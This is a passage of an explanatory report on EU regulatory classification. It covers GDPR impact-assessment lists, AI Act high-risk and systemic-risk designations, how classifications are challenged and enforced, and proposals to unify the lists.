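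Suppose the French authority fines a jeweller for filming two employees all day without a DPIA. Constant monitoring of staff is on the French list. Article 78 of the GDPR lets the jeweller challenge the fine in court, where it could argue that filming two people who guard gold is not likely to result in a high risk. The French court could ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the general test. The French court would probably start from the list and expect the jeweller to show why its case differs. The list would save no work if controllers could freely reopen every entry, but without court review of the entries, a national authority could widen an EU law on its own.

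### People who complain about a missing DPIA

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, people can complain to a supervisory authority if they believe that the processing of their data infringes the regulation. Article 78 lets them take the authority to court if it rejects the complaint, does not handle it, or gives them no update for three months. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that national courts must review rejections in full. In September 2024 it added that an authority that finds a breach need not always impose a fine or an order.

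Article 79 of the GDPR allows a person to sue the controller directly. A rejected applicant could therefore sue the employer that used the CV-ranking tool, but a missing DPIA is a weak ground on its own. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in Case C-60/22 that processing does not become unlawful, in the sense that lets people demand erasure, merely because the controller lacks a record of processing or an agreement with a joint controller. The duty to carry out a DPIA is in the same chapter of the GDPR as those two duties, so an employer would argue that the same reasoning applies. Compensation is no easier to obtain, because the applicant must prove damage as well as a breach.

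The applicant does better to combine a complaint about a missing DPIA with one about the legal basis or an automated decision. Non-profit groups can complain or sue on behalf of people who authorise them, and member states may let such groups act without authorisation. A group helped to start the case against Aena, the Spanish airport operator, by filing a joint complaint with a passenger.

### Assessments that outsiders cannot read

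The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs. The Article 29 Working Party only advised them to consider publishing a summary. The right of access covers a person's own data and, for certain automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved, but not the DPIA. An employer may also refuse to explain the logic by insisting that a recruiter makes the decision.

An applicant has to allege that a document is missing or inadequate without knowing whether it exists. The authority can demand the document only once it takes up the complaint. If the controller is a public body, the applicant can also request the document under national freedom-of-information law, although the controller may black out parts on security or commercial grounds.

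The AI Act will make summaries of a few of these assessments public. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, lists what public authorities, and deployers acting for them, must enter in the EU database when they register. They must provide a summary of their DPIA, if they had to do one, and a summary of the findings of their fundamental rights impact assessment. A public hospital that ranks applicants for nursing posts will have to register both summaries, but a supermarket chain with the same tool will not. A summary shows that an assessment exists, which is often the first thing a complainant needs to know.

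### What a provider still owes when it uses the filter

Providers classify their own AI systems, so a provider that finds the high-risk label too strict has no official decision to appeal. It can change the product or rely on the filter, an exemption for listed systems that perform only minor tasks. The European Commission expects the provider to be able to show that one of the filter's conditions applies.

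The European Commission had proposed that providers using the filter should no longer have to register their systems. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty in the Omnibus on AI, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. The provider must still give:

- its name and contact details, and those of anyone who represents it;
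- the system's trade name;
- the intended purpose;
- the condition of the filter on which it relies;
- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

The provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the member states where it sells the system. It must still write down its full assessment before launch and hand it to a national authority on request, but the public has no right to see it.

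The two deletions make outside scrutiny harder. Suppose a provider registers a tool called "CV Organiser", gives its purpose as "organising job applications" and cites the condition for preparatory tasks. A campaign group cannot tell whether the tool only files CVs or also ranks them, or whether to complain to the regulator in Lisbon or Helsinki. The deletions save the provider little work, because it already has to record its reasons in its own files. The deleted summary would have taken perhaps an hour to write and would have given outsiders something to check.

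### How an authority reverses an exemption

The procedure for suspected misuse of the filter is in Article 80 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 80* page reproduces. It works as follows:

1. A market surveillance authority that has "sufficient reason" to think an exempted system is high-risk evaluates it against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements and sets a deadline.
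3. If people use the system in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. The provider must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, including those outside the authority's own country.
5. If the provider does not act, the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the national market.

Other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object to the national measure. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must follow it. If anyone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the original notification. The provider can go to a national court whenever the authority takes a binding decision against it.

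In the first step, authorities must use the Commission's guidelines in their evaluation, which gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests. A provider that disagrees with a guideline will probably lose before the authority and have to persuade a court.

When an authority finds that a system which presents a risk does not comply with the Act, it must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. Article 80 sets no maximum for correcting a wrongly exempted system. This makes sense for an honest mistake, since a supplier cannot build a risk management system and complete a conformity assessment in three weeks. But employers may go on using a wrongly exempted ranking tool while the supplier does this work.

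Read literally, Article 80 covers only providers that rely on the filter. A provider that claims its tool matches no entry in Annex III has not relied on it, so an authority would have to use its general powers. For instance, it could order the provider to remedy a missing registration or declaration of conformity, and take the tool off the market if the provider refuses. The outcome may be the same, but the authority will find it harder to start a challenge because the tool does not appear in the database.

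Article 80 has applied since August 2026, but the classification rules it relies on do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so no authority has had an exemption to reverse.

### What a wrong classification costs

A provider that corrects an honest mistake by the authority's deadline does not face a fine under Article 80. It faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. The written self-assessment is therefore also evidence of good faith, as long as it describes the real product. A provider that gives an authority misleading information risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

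The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A provider with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. One with a turnover of €100 million now risks up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

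If proper compliance would cost the small supplier €200,000 (an invented figure), a fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile, even if the supplier were certain to be caught. The threat of losing the product matters more, because the supplier's 500 customers would have to stop using the tool and some would want their money back.

The AI Act's list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine includes failing to register a high-risk system, but not failing to register an exempted one. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches outside the list, so a provider that exempts its tool without registering it may face different penalties in different countries. Where the AI Office supervises the system, however, the Omnibus allows it to fine a provider up to the same maximum for breaching any applicable provision, listed or not.

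The AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A small supplier that rents its model from another company answers to a national authority and national courts. If LinkedIn, a designated platform, ranked applicants with its own AI, it would answer to the AI Office and the EU courts. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the companies. Over time, these decisions should give other providers reasoned examples to use.

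### Who can complain about an AI system

Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no specific interest in the matter, but describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those in the GDPR. A trade union could therefore complain about a ranking tool that none of its members has encountered, whereas under the GDPR only people whose own data is involved have a formal right to complain.

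A complainant gets less under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's three-month rule or its right to sue the controller. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, remedies under other laws remain available, so a rejected applicant can still use the GDPR or discrimination law. The EU's law on representative actions now also covers the AI Act, so approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers. That should help borrowers with a wrong credit score more than job applicants, whose status as consumers is doubtful.

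The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page describes an online form for complaints about systems the AI Office supervises. Complainants must give their name, the country and a detailed account of the suspected breach. If the complaint belongs with a national authority, the AI Office may pass it on, but only with the complainant's consent. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that both affected people and public interest organisations can use the form. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can also ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must reply within four months.

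A system's classification affects what a complainant can find out. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, deployers must explain, if asked, the role of a high-risk system from Annex III in a decision that significantly affects the person asking. Deployers must also tell people when using such a system to help make decisions about them. If a supplier wrongly exempts a tool that ranks job applicants, the employer using it has neither duty under the Act. Applicants then lose information that might have led them to report the mistake.

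### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP can dispute the label of systemic risk by submitting arguments with its notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, these must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If they do not, the Commission must reject them and the label stays.

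The word "exceptionally" already seems dated, because more than a hundred models are forecast to exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. A provider could reasonably argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities if forty others outperform it. Accepting that argument would require the Commission to exempt most models above the threshold, while rejecting it would leave the label on many models that do not fit the Act's definition.

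A provider can also request reassessment of a model that the Commission designated individually. It must wait at least six months after the designation and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the label, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that failed to rebut the presumption has no equivalent right, even if its model is three years old and unremarkable by then. There seems to be no good reason for the difference, and the Commission could remove it in practice by considering new arguments from these providers too.

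A provider can challenge both a classification and a fine in the EU courts. It has two months to bring an action before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The General Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so challenging one carries some risk. It can only annul a classification or let it stand, and it usually gives the Commission considerable latitude on complex technical questions.

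The Commission has no deadline for answering the provider's arguments. Until it answers, the provider must follow the rules and has no rejection to appeal. The provider could formally call on the Commission to act and, after two months without a response, sue it for failing to do so, but few companies would want to begin their relationship with a new regulator that way.

### Three companies that contested a number

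No court has ruled on a systemic-risk classification, but the General Court has ruled on two other EU laws that place extra duties on companies above a numerical threshold. The Digital Services Act classifies platforms with at least 45 million monthly users as "very large online platforms". The Digital Markets Act covers "gatekeepers", which control important access points between businesses and consumers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, it is worth at least €75 billion and runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

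| Company | Main argument | What the General Court held | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, July 2024 | It meets the gatekeeper figures, but they give a false picture of TikTok | The arguments were too weak to overturn the presumption | Lodged in 2024 |
| Zalando, September 2025 | Only customers exposed to outside sellers count as users | All users count if the company cannot separate them | Announced |
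| Amazon, November 2025 | The threshold itself breaches fundamental rights | The threshold and the duties are proportionate | Announced |

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, was the first platform to challenge its designation under the Digital Services Act, according to *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules* (Kroet, 2025). It sells its own goods and also lets other sellers use its site. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains that only the second activity falls under the Act, so Zalando wanted to exclude people who bought only from Zalando itself. It calculated from the value of outside sellers' sales that it had about 30 million users. The Commission considered the platform to have more than 45 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), and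 heise online's *Classification as VLOP* gives the Commission's total as 83 million.

The Court accepted that Zalando's own sales were not a platform service. But Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* reports that the Commission could treat all of Zalando's users as exposed to outside sellers' offers, because Zalando could not tell which users had seen them. The Court also rejected Zalando's claims that the threshold was unclear, unequal and disproportionate.

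In Case T-367/23, Amazon argued that marketplaces do not create systemic risks and that the duties infringed its freedom to conduct a business, its property rights and its right to equal treatment. It did not dispute its number of users. The General Court acknowledged that the duties could be costly but held that the legislature had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that marketplaces of this size can spread illegal products or infringe consumers' rights on a large scale.

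The ByteDance case, T-1077/23, is the closest to a dispute over a model's classification, because the Digital Markets Act uses nearly the same words as Article 52 of the AI Act to let a company rebut the presumption. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that its market value came mainly from China and that TikTok was a challenger to larger networks rather than an entrenched power. The General Court replied that a high global value reflected the company's financial strength and its potential to earn money from European users. TikTok had also reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, even after rivals launched competing video services. The Court found some errors in the Commission's decision, but none serious enough to change the result.

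Other companies have rebutted the same presumption without going to court. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser did not qualify as gateways, although all three met the numerical thresholds.

### From counting users to counting compute

The Zalando ruling suggests that if a company's records can't separate what counts toward a threshold from what doesn't, the regulator may count everything. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 on the same computers for a mixture of generating synthetic data and unrelated research. If it cannot separate the synthetic data from the research, the Commission could plausibly count all 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The comparison is imperfect, because the Digital Services Act defines an active user in some detail, while the AI Act refers only to the cumulative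 computation used for training. A court would therefore have more room to decide what that computation includes.

The Commission's guidelines on counting compute may be easier to challenge than the threshold. One week after the Zalando ruling, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Its method for counting compute is in non-binding guidelines. A developer that exceeds 10^25 FLOP only because the guidelines count the compute used to generate its synthetic data could ask a court to disregard them and rely on the text of the AI Act.

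A challenge to the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary would probably fail, as Amazon's and Zalando's challenges to the 45 million threshold did. But compute is a less direct measure of potential harm than the number of users, which shows how many people a harmful product or post could reach. Training compute only suggests what a model can do, and the connection weakens as developers become more efficient. EU courts normally judge a law's validity by what legislators knew when they adopted it, so evidence from 2026 would do little to undermine a threshold adopted in 2024. A provider could make better use of that evidence when arguing to the Commission about its own model.

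ByteDance's defeat and the three successful rebuttals indicate that a challenger needs evidence about its particular service, and that general complaints about the measure are not enough. For a model, that would mean test results showing how far it is behind the leaders, including on dangerous tasks. The Digital Markets Act also requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The AI Act omits that condition, so a provider might succeed with somewhat weaker arguments.

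Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must end a platform's designation if the platform stays below 45 million users for a year. A model classified by its training compute cannot leave the category in this way, because the compute used to train it never falls. Only a higher threshold or a decision about that model can remove the label.

Litigation is slow by the standards of AI development. The Zalando judgment came 28 months after the designation, and the ByteDance case took eight months even under a fast-track procedure. A court challenge does not suspend the company's duties unless a judge orders it, and the courts have been reluctant to do so. ByteDance's request for a suspension failed in February 2024. Amazon won a partial suspension of its duty to publish a database of advertisements in September 2023, but lost it on appeal six months later. A model provider would therefore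 have to comply throughout the case, and might no longer be selling the model by the time it won.

### A model that lacks the label

Outsiders have few ways to argue that the Commission should classify a model as posing systemic risk. A campaign group can see which platforms are close to the user threshold because platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, but developers do not have to publish how much compute they use to train models.

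Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but only for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The duty to notify the Commission is in Article 52, so the channel does not cover a failure to notify. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover breaches by model providers at all. The supplier of the CV-ranking tool could complain that its model provider had not assessed systemic risks, but it would then have to argue that the model belonged in the systemic-risk category. It would also have to sign the complaint. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused provider can obtain access to the file, which the Commission keeps for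 ten years after closing the case. A small supplier may therefore not want to accuse the company its product depends on.

Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through the whistleblower tool. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model that meets the conditions for the label. Anybody else can only send information to the panel or the Commission, with no guarantee that either will act on it.

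Going to court is even harder for campaign groups, because they can sue over a Commission decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly and individually. Groups that defend a general interest rarely meet that test. They can support a classification in court, but only if the Commission has designated a company and the company has sued. According to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*, the European Information Society Institute joined the Zalando case on the Commission's side, as did the European Parliament and the Council.

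## How one list is kept uniform across countries and up to date

Lawsuits and complaints settle classifications one at a time, often years after a product went on sale or the processing began. Companies that work in several countries need the same answer everywhere, and sooner. Data protection started with a separate list in each country, which the EU is now considering merging. The AI Act started with a single list, so national authorities can differ only in how they interpret and enforce it. Both kinds of list must also be updated as technology changes.

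### The proposal for a single DPIA list

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus proposal, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would replace the national blacklists of processing that needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with one EU list, make a whitelist compulsory, and add a common template and method for DPIAs.

The Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper, reproduces the proposed text. The procedure would be as follows:

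1. The EDPB drafts the two lists, the template and the method, and sends them to the Commission within nine months of the new rules starting to apply.
2. The Commission reviews the drafts "as necessary" and can change them.
3. The Commission adopts the result as an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply an existing law. A committee of member states votes on it first, and a qualified majority can block it.
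4. The EDPB reassesses everything at least every three years and proposes updates, which go through the same procedure.

National lists would remain valid until the Commission adopts the EU ones, and the proposal sets no deadline for that. If the new rules started to apply in July 2027 (an invented date), the EDPB's drafts would be due in April 2028. Until at least then, controllers would use lists that mostly date from 2018 and 2019.

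National authorities could no longer draw up lists or add entries of their own, and the EDPB would no longer review national lists. Authorities would also lose their entries on purely local processing, which the EDPB had left alone in its first review. They could still publish guidance, and member states could still pass more specific laws on employees' data.

The general test in Article 35(1) would not change, so a controller would still have to assess unlisted processing. But more duties would depend on whether a risk is "high". Controllers must currently report a data breach to the authority unless it is unlikely to cause any risk. Under the proposal, they would report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, and the EDPB would draft a separate list of those. A craftsman with a simple customer file could also leave out some of the information controllers normally give people, unless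 the processing is likely to be high-risk under Article 35. Germany would add another threshold, requiring larger organisations to report any breach that poses "more than a low risk".

### What the merged list might contain

The proposal does not specify how the EDPB should merge the national lists, and the result would depend heavily on the method. Rintamäki and colleagues counted 96 activities that authorities had added to the GDPR's own cases. If the EDPB kept all of them, a company in Malta, whose authority added five, would face a far longer list. If it kept only those on every national list, almost none would remain. A majority rule would keep location data and employee activities, but not AI, which only five countries listed.

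The 43 activities that appear on only one country's list would be the most likely to be dropped, including whistleblowing systems, which France lists. A French company with a whistleblowing hotline would then have to check it against the nine criteria itself. Since the French authority considers that such systems meet three of them, the company would normally still need a DPIA. Dropping an entry would therefore matter mainly for controllers that apply the criteria carelessly.

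The whitelist could change more, especially for small firms. For a single whitelist, the EDPB would have to choose between the French exemption for personnel management at employers with fewer than 250 people and the narrower Spanish and Czech ones. If it chose the French one, a bakery with twelve staff in a country without a whitelist would no longer have to write down why its payroll needs no DPIA. If it chose a narrower one, small French firms would lose their exemption for staff evaluations. An exemption that proved too broad would also let controllers in every country skip the assessment, whereas today it would affect only one country.

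### Who should have the final say

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, supported the single lists in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026*, adopted on 10 February 2026. They expect common lists to clarify when a DPIA is necessary and to reduce companies' costs, although they think the current review procedure already serves its purpose.

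They object to the Commission's power to rewrite the drafts, arguing that the wording leaves the Commission too much discretion and does not require it to consult the EDPB about its changes. They want the EDPB to both prepare and approve the lists, as it already approves the criteria for the European Data Protection Seal certificate. The EDPB is independent, and its members are the authorities that enforce the rules.

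The proposal would also apply the lists to the EU's own institutions, for which the EDPS currently writes them. The Commission would then help decide when it must carry out a DPIA itself. The EDPB and EDPS recommend dropping this part, which would remove the conflict of interest without affecting companies.

Germany took a similar position on 30 January 2026. In its redraft, the EDPB would "establish and make public" the lists, and the Commission would have no role. Germany argued that involving the Commission would slow the procedure, since the EDPB would be doing the work anyway. The only other comments in the Council's paper are Spain's, on the cookie rules.

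EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, supports consistent criteria for DPIAs in its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article*, because they help both controllers and the people whose data they use. But it wants the supervisory authorities to keep responsibility for the lists, coordinated through the EDPB, and warns that the Commission's proposed powers would "risk politicising technical risk assessments".

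That warning is most persuasive for the whitelist. The Commission presents the proposal as a way to reduce administrative burdens, so it would have a reason to widen exemptions that the EDPB had drafted narrowly. But the Commission answers to the European Parliament, and member states could block its version, whereas nobody could easily overrule a list approved by the EDPB. The EDPB's own record is also mixed, since it deleted three countries' figures for "large scale" without offering anything equally easy to apply.

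EU financial law offers a compromise. The European Securities and Markets Authority drafts technical standards and the Commission adopts them, but the Commission may not change a draft without first coordinating with the authority. Under a similar rule for DPIA lists, the Commission would still adopt the legal act but would have to discuss any change with the regulators.

The Digital Omnibus proposal was still pending in early December 2026, so the national lists continue to apply. The Commission published it on the same day in 2025 as its proposal for the Omnibus on AI, which became law within nine months. Legislators had to finish the AI proposal before August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have started. The GDPR changes have no such deadline, and the single DPIA list is in the same package as much more controversial changes, such as a narrower definition of personal data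 that the EDPB and EDPS strongly urge legislators to reject. The list therefore has to wait for agreement on largely unrelated matters.

### The EDPB's common form

The EDPB can harmonise the DPIA document without a new law. It announced a template on 14 April 2026 as part of a commitment to make compliance easier (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). The EDPB (2026) planned to finalise the template after the public consultation, and all national authorities would then begin to adopt it. Each could use it as the only template in its country or as a "meta-template" with which national forms must be compatible.

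The EDPB encourages organisations to use its common DPIA template. In *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* (2026), the law firm Matheson says that using it is voluntary for now, warns that it may become mandatory, and advises controllers to compare it with their own forms. If the Digital Omnibus proposal passes, the Commission would also adopt a common template, so organisations might have to change forms twice.

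The meta-template option lets a country keep a form that its companies already know. The EDPB and EDPS also want the proposed common method to be a guided process rather than "a mere documentation or checklist exercise", so that organisations could continue to use their existing tools. A common form would help a company that operates in several countries write one document for all of them, but regulators might still judge it differently. Even an official tool does not guarantee an adequate DPIA. The Spanish authority fined Aena partly for relying only on the authority's own risk software.

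### How national readings of the AI Act can differ

Member states cannot add uses to Annex III, so a government that considers an unlisted use dangerous has to persuade the Commission or the EU legislature to add it. However, Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states give workers more protection when employers use AI.

Authorities can still read the same entry differently. Suppose a supplier sells a CV search tool that shows the closest matches first. The Portuguese authority might accept this as a preparatory task that qualifies for the filter, while the Finnish authority might see it as profiling, which rules the filter out. Authorities within one country may also disagree, because financial supervisors generally check banks' AI systems and other authorities check recruitment software.

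The European Commission's non-binding guidelines are the main tool for keeping the list uniform across countries. Member states must take them into account when setting penalties, as the Omnibus requires, and the Commission must involve the AI Board when it writes the guidelines.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office attends without a vote, and the EDPS is an observer. The Board gives opinions and recommendations, including on possible changes to Annex III, and has a standing group in which market surveillance authorities can compare cases. It cannot decide cases itself, unlike the EDPB, which can issue a binding decision when data-protection authorities disagree about a cross-border case. This may be partly because the EDPB consists of independent regulators, whereas the AI Board's members represent their governments. Under the AI Act, the Commission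 resolves disagreements.

### When national authorities disagree

The Commission rules on a national measure only if an authority restricts a system and another authority or the Commission objects. Whether that happens depends largely on the provider.

In the example, the Finnish authority might order the supplier to treat its search tool as high-risk. If the supplier complies, it has to correct the tool throughout the EU. Finland then does not need to restrict the tool, so the Portuguese authority has no measure to object to and its more generous reading has no effect. If the supplier refuses, Finland can take the tool off its market. If Portugal objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. If it is, the other countries must act as well. If not, Finland must withdraw the measure.

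A strict authority has more influence than a lenient one, because a small supplier is likely to comply rather than lose a market while it waits for the Commission to decide. So the strictest active regulator could set the standard for small suppliers across the EU without the Commission ever ruling. This would make the classification uniform, but not necessarily correct. The effect also depends on at least one authority having enough staff to check classifications, and several countries were late in setting up their authorities.

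### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

The problem does not arise for systems that the AI Office supervises, because the European Parliament and Council gave it exclusive responsibility for them. These include systems built on a model from another company in the provider's group. The table shows who would supervise different providers, assuming that none of their systems is part of such a platform unless stated.

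| Provider and system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Small supplier's CV-ranking tool, built on another company's model | National authority |
| The same kind of tool, from a company that also made the model | AI Office |
| A tool from one company and a model from its parent company | AI Office |
| Ranking of applicants built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| AI in a medical device, built on the manufacturer's own model | National authority |
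| Safety component for a water network, built on the provider's own model | National authority |
| Assistant for judges, built on the provider's own model | National authority |

National supervisors also keep certain systems provided by banks, police forces and border authorities.

The AI Office is responsible for the provider but usually not for its customers. An employer that uses a ranking tool remains under the authority in its own country, unless it belongs to the same group as the provider. Two regulators could therefore classify the same tool differently, and Article 75 does not settle which view prevails. They must cooperate, and the AI Office will usually know more about the tool.

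When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, it must send the request through its country's single point of contact. The request must name the provider or deployer, describe the facts, and identify the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either state that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. If it acts, it must report major developments and the outcome.

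The four-month limit applies only to this reply, and the investigation has no deadline. A national authority that disagrees with a refusal also has less power than under the GDPR, where it can object to another regulator's draft decision and take the dispute to the EDPB. But the AI Office has exclusive authority only under the AI Act, so Italy's Garante, which has fined two chatbot companies under data-protection law, could continue to fine such companies.

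The AI Office can also close a case by making a provider's promises binding. This may get a tool corrected quickly, but the decision might not settle whether the tool was high-risk, in which case other providers would learn less from it than from a reasoned finding. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure, and lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

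### Adding uses to Annex III

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add or modify uses in Annex III by delegated act, if two conditions are met. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and it must pose a risk equal to or greater than that of the systems already listed. The Commission must consider eleven factors:

- the system's purpose, how widely people use it or are likely to use it, and the data it processes;
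- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it;
- any documented harm or serious concerns, and how severe and widespread the harm could be;
- whether people depend on the outcome, whether they are in a weaker position, and whether the outcome is easy to reverse;
- the benefits of the system, and how well existing EU law already prevents the risk or provides redress.

Sensitive data, scale and vulnerable people also appear among the nine criteria for DPIAs. But Article 7 also deals directly with severity, and with past harm, which critics found missing from the nine criteria. Assessing these factors is more practical under Article 7 because the Commission does it, with specialist staff and time, whereas a bakery or a school has to apply the nine criteria itself.

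The Commission could, for example, consider adding the tools that candidates use to rank vacancies. These fall within the area of employment, and the Commission already accepts that they may indirectly affect who gets a job. It would be difficult to show that they are at least as risky as the listed systems, and Article 7 does not specify which of those systems to compare them with. A vacancy tool might be as risky as software that allocates places in vocational training, yet much less risky than software that predicts reoffending. Comparing new systems with the least risky entry would therefore allow many more additions than comparing them with the average.

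Companion chatbots cannot be added in this way, because none of the eight areas covers them. Only the European Parliament and the Council can create a new area, on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission must report on the need for new areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. The second condition is hard to meet because a use taken off the list loses the safeguards that come with it, so the Commission would probably have to point to another law that offers similar protection. The Commission can also change the conditions of the filter, which may be an easier way to exempt harmless systems.

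The Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three months. An objection from either blocks the act. The Commission can adopt delegated acts for five years from 1 August 2024, and this power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

### The annual review so far

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether Annex III and the list of prohibited practices need to change, and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. Two of these reviews were due by August 2026. The Commission's 2025 consultation on the high-risk rules also asked for views on changes to both lists. Annex III still has its original 25 entries, and the Omnibus changed several other annexes but not this one.

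Legislators did change the list of prohibited practices, using the Omnibus to ban systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Its recitals mention the spread of "nudification" apps and an "urgent need" for an explicit ban. A visible scandal with identifiable victims can thus lead to a change within months. The uses in Annex III are less likely to attract that kind of attention because, for example, an unfair hiring score leaves little trace.

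It is too early to call the reviews of Annex III a failure. The duties for the systems it lists do not apply until December 2027, so few authorities can have experience of its gaps yet. The Commission would also have had trouble justifying a longer list while legislators were postponing the duties for the existing one.

The table compares how each type of list changes.

| | National DPIA lists | Proposed EU DPIA lists | Annex III of the AI Act |
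|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts changes | National authority | EDPB | Commission |
| Who adopts them | National authority, after an EDPB opinion if the entry has cross-border effects | Commission | Commission |
| Who can stop them | EDPB, through its dispute procedure | A qualified majority of member states | Parliament or Council |
| Required review | None | At least every three years | Every year |
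| Limits on new entries | Processing must be likely to result in a high risk | The same | Existing areas, and a risk at least equal to that of listed uses |
| Risky uses that are not listed | General test applies | General test applies | Not high-risk |

National authorities rarely revised their DPIA lists, since they had no duty to do so and could publish guidance more easily. The AI Act addresses the lack of a duty, but guidance is still easier. The Commission can reinterpret an entry in its guidelines without giving the Parliament or the Council a chance to object, so it may stretch "recruitment" to cover a new tool rather than add the tool to the list. That is quicker, but a provider could ask a court to reject the interpretation, whereas a delegated act would bind the provider.

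Because Annex III has no general test behind it, its annual review matters far more than any revision of the DPIA lists.

### What uniform lists gain and lose

The case for uniform lists is strongest for companies that operate in several countries. If checking a plan against one list costs €200 (the invented figure used earlier), a company with the same customer database in ten countries spends €2,000 to check against ten lists and €200 to check against one, not counting translations. Uniform lists also benefit individuals, since a job applicant in Malta has the same interest in a proper assessment as one in France.

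Uniformity matters even more under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Each employer carries out a DPIA for its own processing, so a difference between two countries affects only employers that operate in both. A supplier, however, sells the same product everywhere and cannot easily treat it as high-risk in one country and exempt in another. If each country had its own version of Annex III, most suppliers would in practice end up following the strictest one or leaving some markets.

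A national regulator, however, knows the local registers, employment practices and public services, and can list a local risk that an EU body would overlook. A single list also spreads its drafters' mistakes to every country. With different lists, regulators could in theory find out which of Austria's weighted criteria, France's examples or Ireland's single page leads the most controllers to carry out the DPIAs they should.

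Regulators seem to have learned little from the differences between national lists. Rintamäki and colleagues compared what the lists contain, not how controllers used them, and the fines recorded in each country depend more on how active its authority is than on how good its list is. The argument that different lists let regulators experiment would be stronger if somebody had measured the results. The gain from a single DPIA list would also be limited, because regulators have rarely relied on a list to decide that a DPIA was missing. It would mainly help controllers plan ahead.

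The AI Act allows some national experiments in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Each member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, and the AI Office may set up its own for the systems it supervises. A sandbox cannot change Annex III, but suppliers will bring products to it whose class is in doubt, such as search tools that rank their results. If the Commission collected those cases from all member states, its annual review would have evidence about unclear entries before the first disputes reached court.
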